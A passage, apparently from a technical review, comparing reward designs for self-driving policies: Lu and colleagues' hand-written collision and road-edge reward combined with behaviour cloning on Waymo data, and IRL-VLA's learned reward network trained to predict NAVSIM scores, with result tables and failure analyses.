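Bronstein and colleagues leave driving a real car to future work. Their simulated car can make movements that a real one could not, so a real car would need an additional controller to follow the plan as closely as possible. Hu and colleagues warn that subtle differences in sensor noise, vehicle handling or other people's behaviour can make a policy that is perfect in simulation fail on the road.

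### A simple hand-written reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, took a different approach to Waymo's difficult scenes. They gave up the learned reward and combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning on a reward that fits in two lines:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0), where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and

R_road equals −1 − e, limited to between −2 and 0, where e is the car's distance to the road edge, taken as negative while it is on the road.

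A car that stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road gets a reward of zero. A car 0.4 metres from a parked van and 0.5 metres inside the edge gets −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1. Training maximises the discounted total of this reward plus the weighted log-probability of the recorded actions. The recordings mostly determine the policy's behaviour in familiar situations, and the reward mostly determines it in unfamiliar ones.

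The training data consisted of 6.4 million ten-second recordings, again from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Training on the most difficult 10% of scenes gave the best results overall, and the table shows how often each policy trained this way collided or left the road. The last column compares how far each policy travelled along the route with how far the recorded driver did.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
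|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Hand-written reward alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus hand-written reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

(The difficult scenes come from different recordings than the "all scenes" test, which is why the combined method can fail less often on the hardest 10% than overall.)

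On the hardest 1% of scenes, about 1,200 in all, the combined method failed 38% less often than adversarial imitation, with roughly 31 failures compared with 51. Lu and colleagues suggest that adversarial imitation does worse because it does not explicitly penalise collisions, so it may overlook a slight scrape in an otherwise realistic drive. They examined 40 failures of each method. For the adversarial policy, 16 were scrapes along the side of the car and eight were departures from the road, compared with eight and two for the combined method. In 15 of the combined method's failures, the car it was driving left the recorded path and a replayed car ran into it, a collision that a real driver might have avoided.

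In the same sample, the combined policy strayed into another lane and collided in seven cases, which the adversarial policy never did. The reward has no term for lanes, so the combined policy had to learn about them from the recordings alone. The combined policy also covered only 88% of the recorded distance. A small extra reward for progress corrected much of this shortfall without making the car much less safe, but a large one caused more failures.

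### When is a learned reward needed?

Lu and colleagues' results are evidence that a good driving policy does not require a learned reward. An engineer can easily write a reward that penalizes collisions, but it is much harder to specify the rest of human driving. The policy trained on the hand-written reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and made little progress. In one scene it slowed down in the middle of an intersection and another car hit it from behind. Behavioral cloning, which uses no reward, could supply the human driving behavior that the hand-written reward left out.

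Adversarial imitation still has some advantages in ordinary traffic. It made more progress than the combined method and had a slightly lower failure rate over all scenes, although the 0.36 percentage point difference in failure rate is about as large as the variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues did not test adversarial imitation with the same hand-written reward added, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues had essentially done on the motorway. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement on difficult scenes came from replacing the learned reward and how much would have come from penalising collisions in either method.

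These comparisons cover policies used in the conditions in which they were trained. A reward that a planner could optimise again in different conditions, such as on a wet road, would also be useful, but neither Waymo study tried to recover one.

### Learning a simulator's scores

More recent systems connect a policy directly to the car's cameras, so the simulator has to produce realistic images, which takes a lot of computation. *IRL-VLA* (Jiang, Heng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a learned reward. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which combines a network trained on images and text with one that proposes trajectories. The policy learns first by imitating human drives and then by reinforcement learning.

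The reward network learns to predict scores from a simulator called NAVSIM, which rates trajectories by written rules about at-fault collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights, progress, comfort and so on. The network receives camera images and a proposed trajectory, and predicts eight of the simulator's nine scores. The reward combines these predictions using the benchmark's own weights. Human drives supply some of the trajectories for the simulator to score, but training never looks for a reward that explains why the humans drove as they did, so despite the method's name, this is not IRL in the strict sense. The network is a fast approximation of a hand-written reward, so apart from its errors it reflects only the preferences that the benchmark's designers wrote down.

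Other systems from 2025, including ReCogDrive and RAD, use a simulator more directly during reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive also combines a vision-language model with a trajectory planner, while RAD trains in a photorealistic reconstruction of real scenes. Jiang and colleagues argue that producing photorealistic images takes too much computation and that the images still differ from what real cameras record.

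The table shows how reinforcement learning changed their own policy's scores on a NAVSIM benchmark of 136 difficult scenes. Higher scores are better.

| Score | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Progress | 83.9 | 96.2 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.3 | 96.9 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Extended comfort | 76.0 | 72.4 |

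The overall score rose by half a point because the car made much more progress, but its collision and road-keeping scores fell. Extended comfort fell the most. Jiang and colleagues left only this score out of the reward, because measuring it takes two simulations per scene. The improvement also depended on the weight given to imitation during reinforcement learning. They tried three weights, and two of them gave overall scores of 73.9 and 73.4, below the score before reinforcement learning. A half-point gain on so few scenes, with other road users who do not react to the car, is weak evidence that the learned reward improved the driving.
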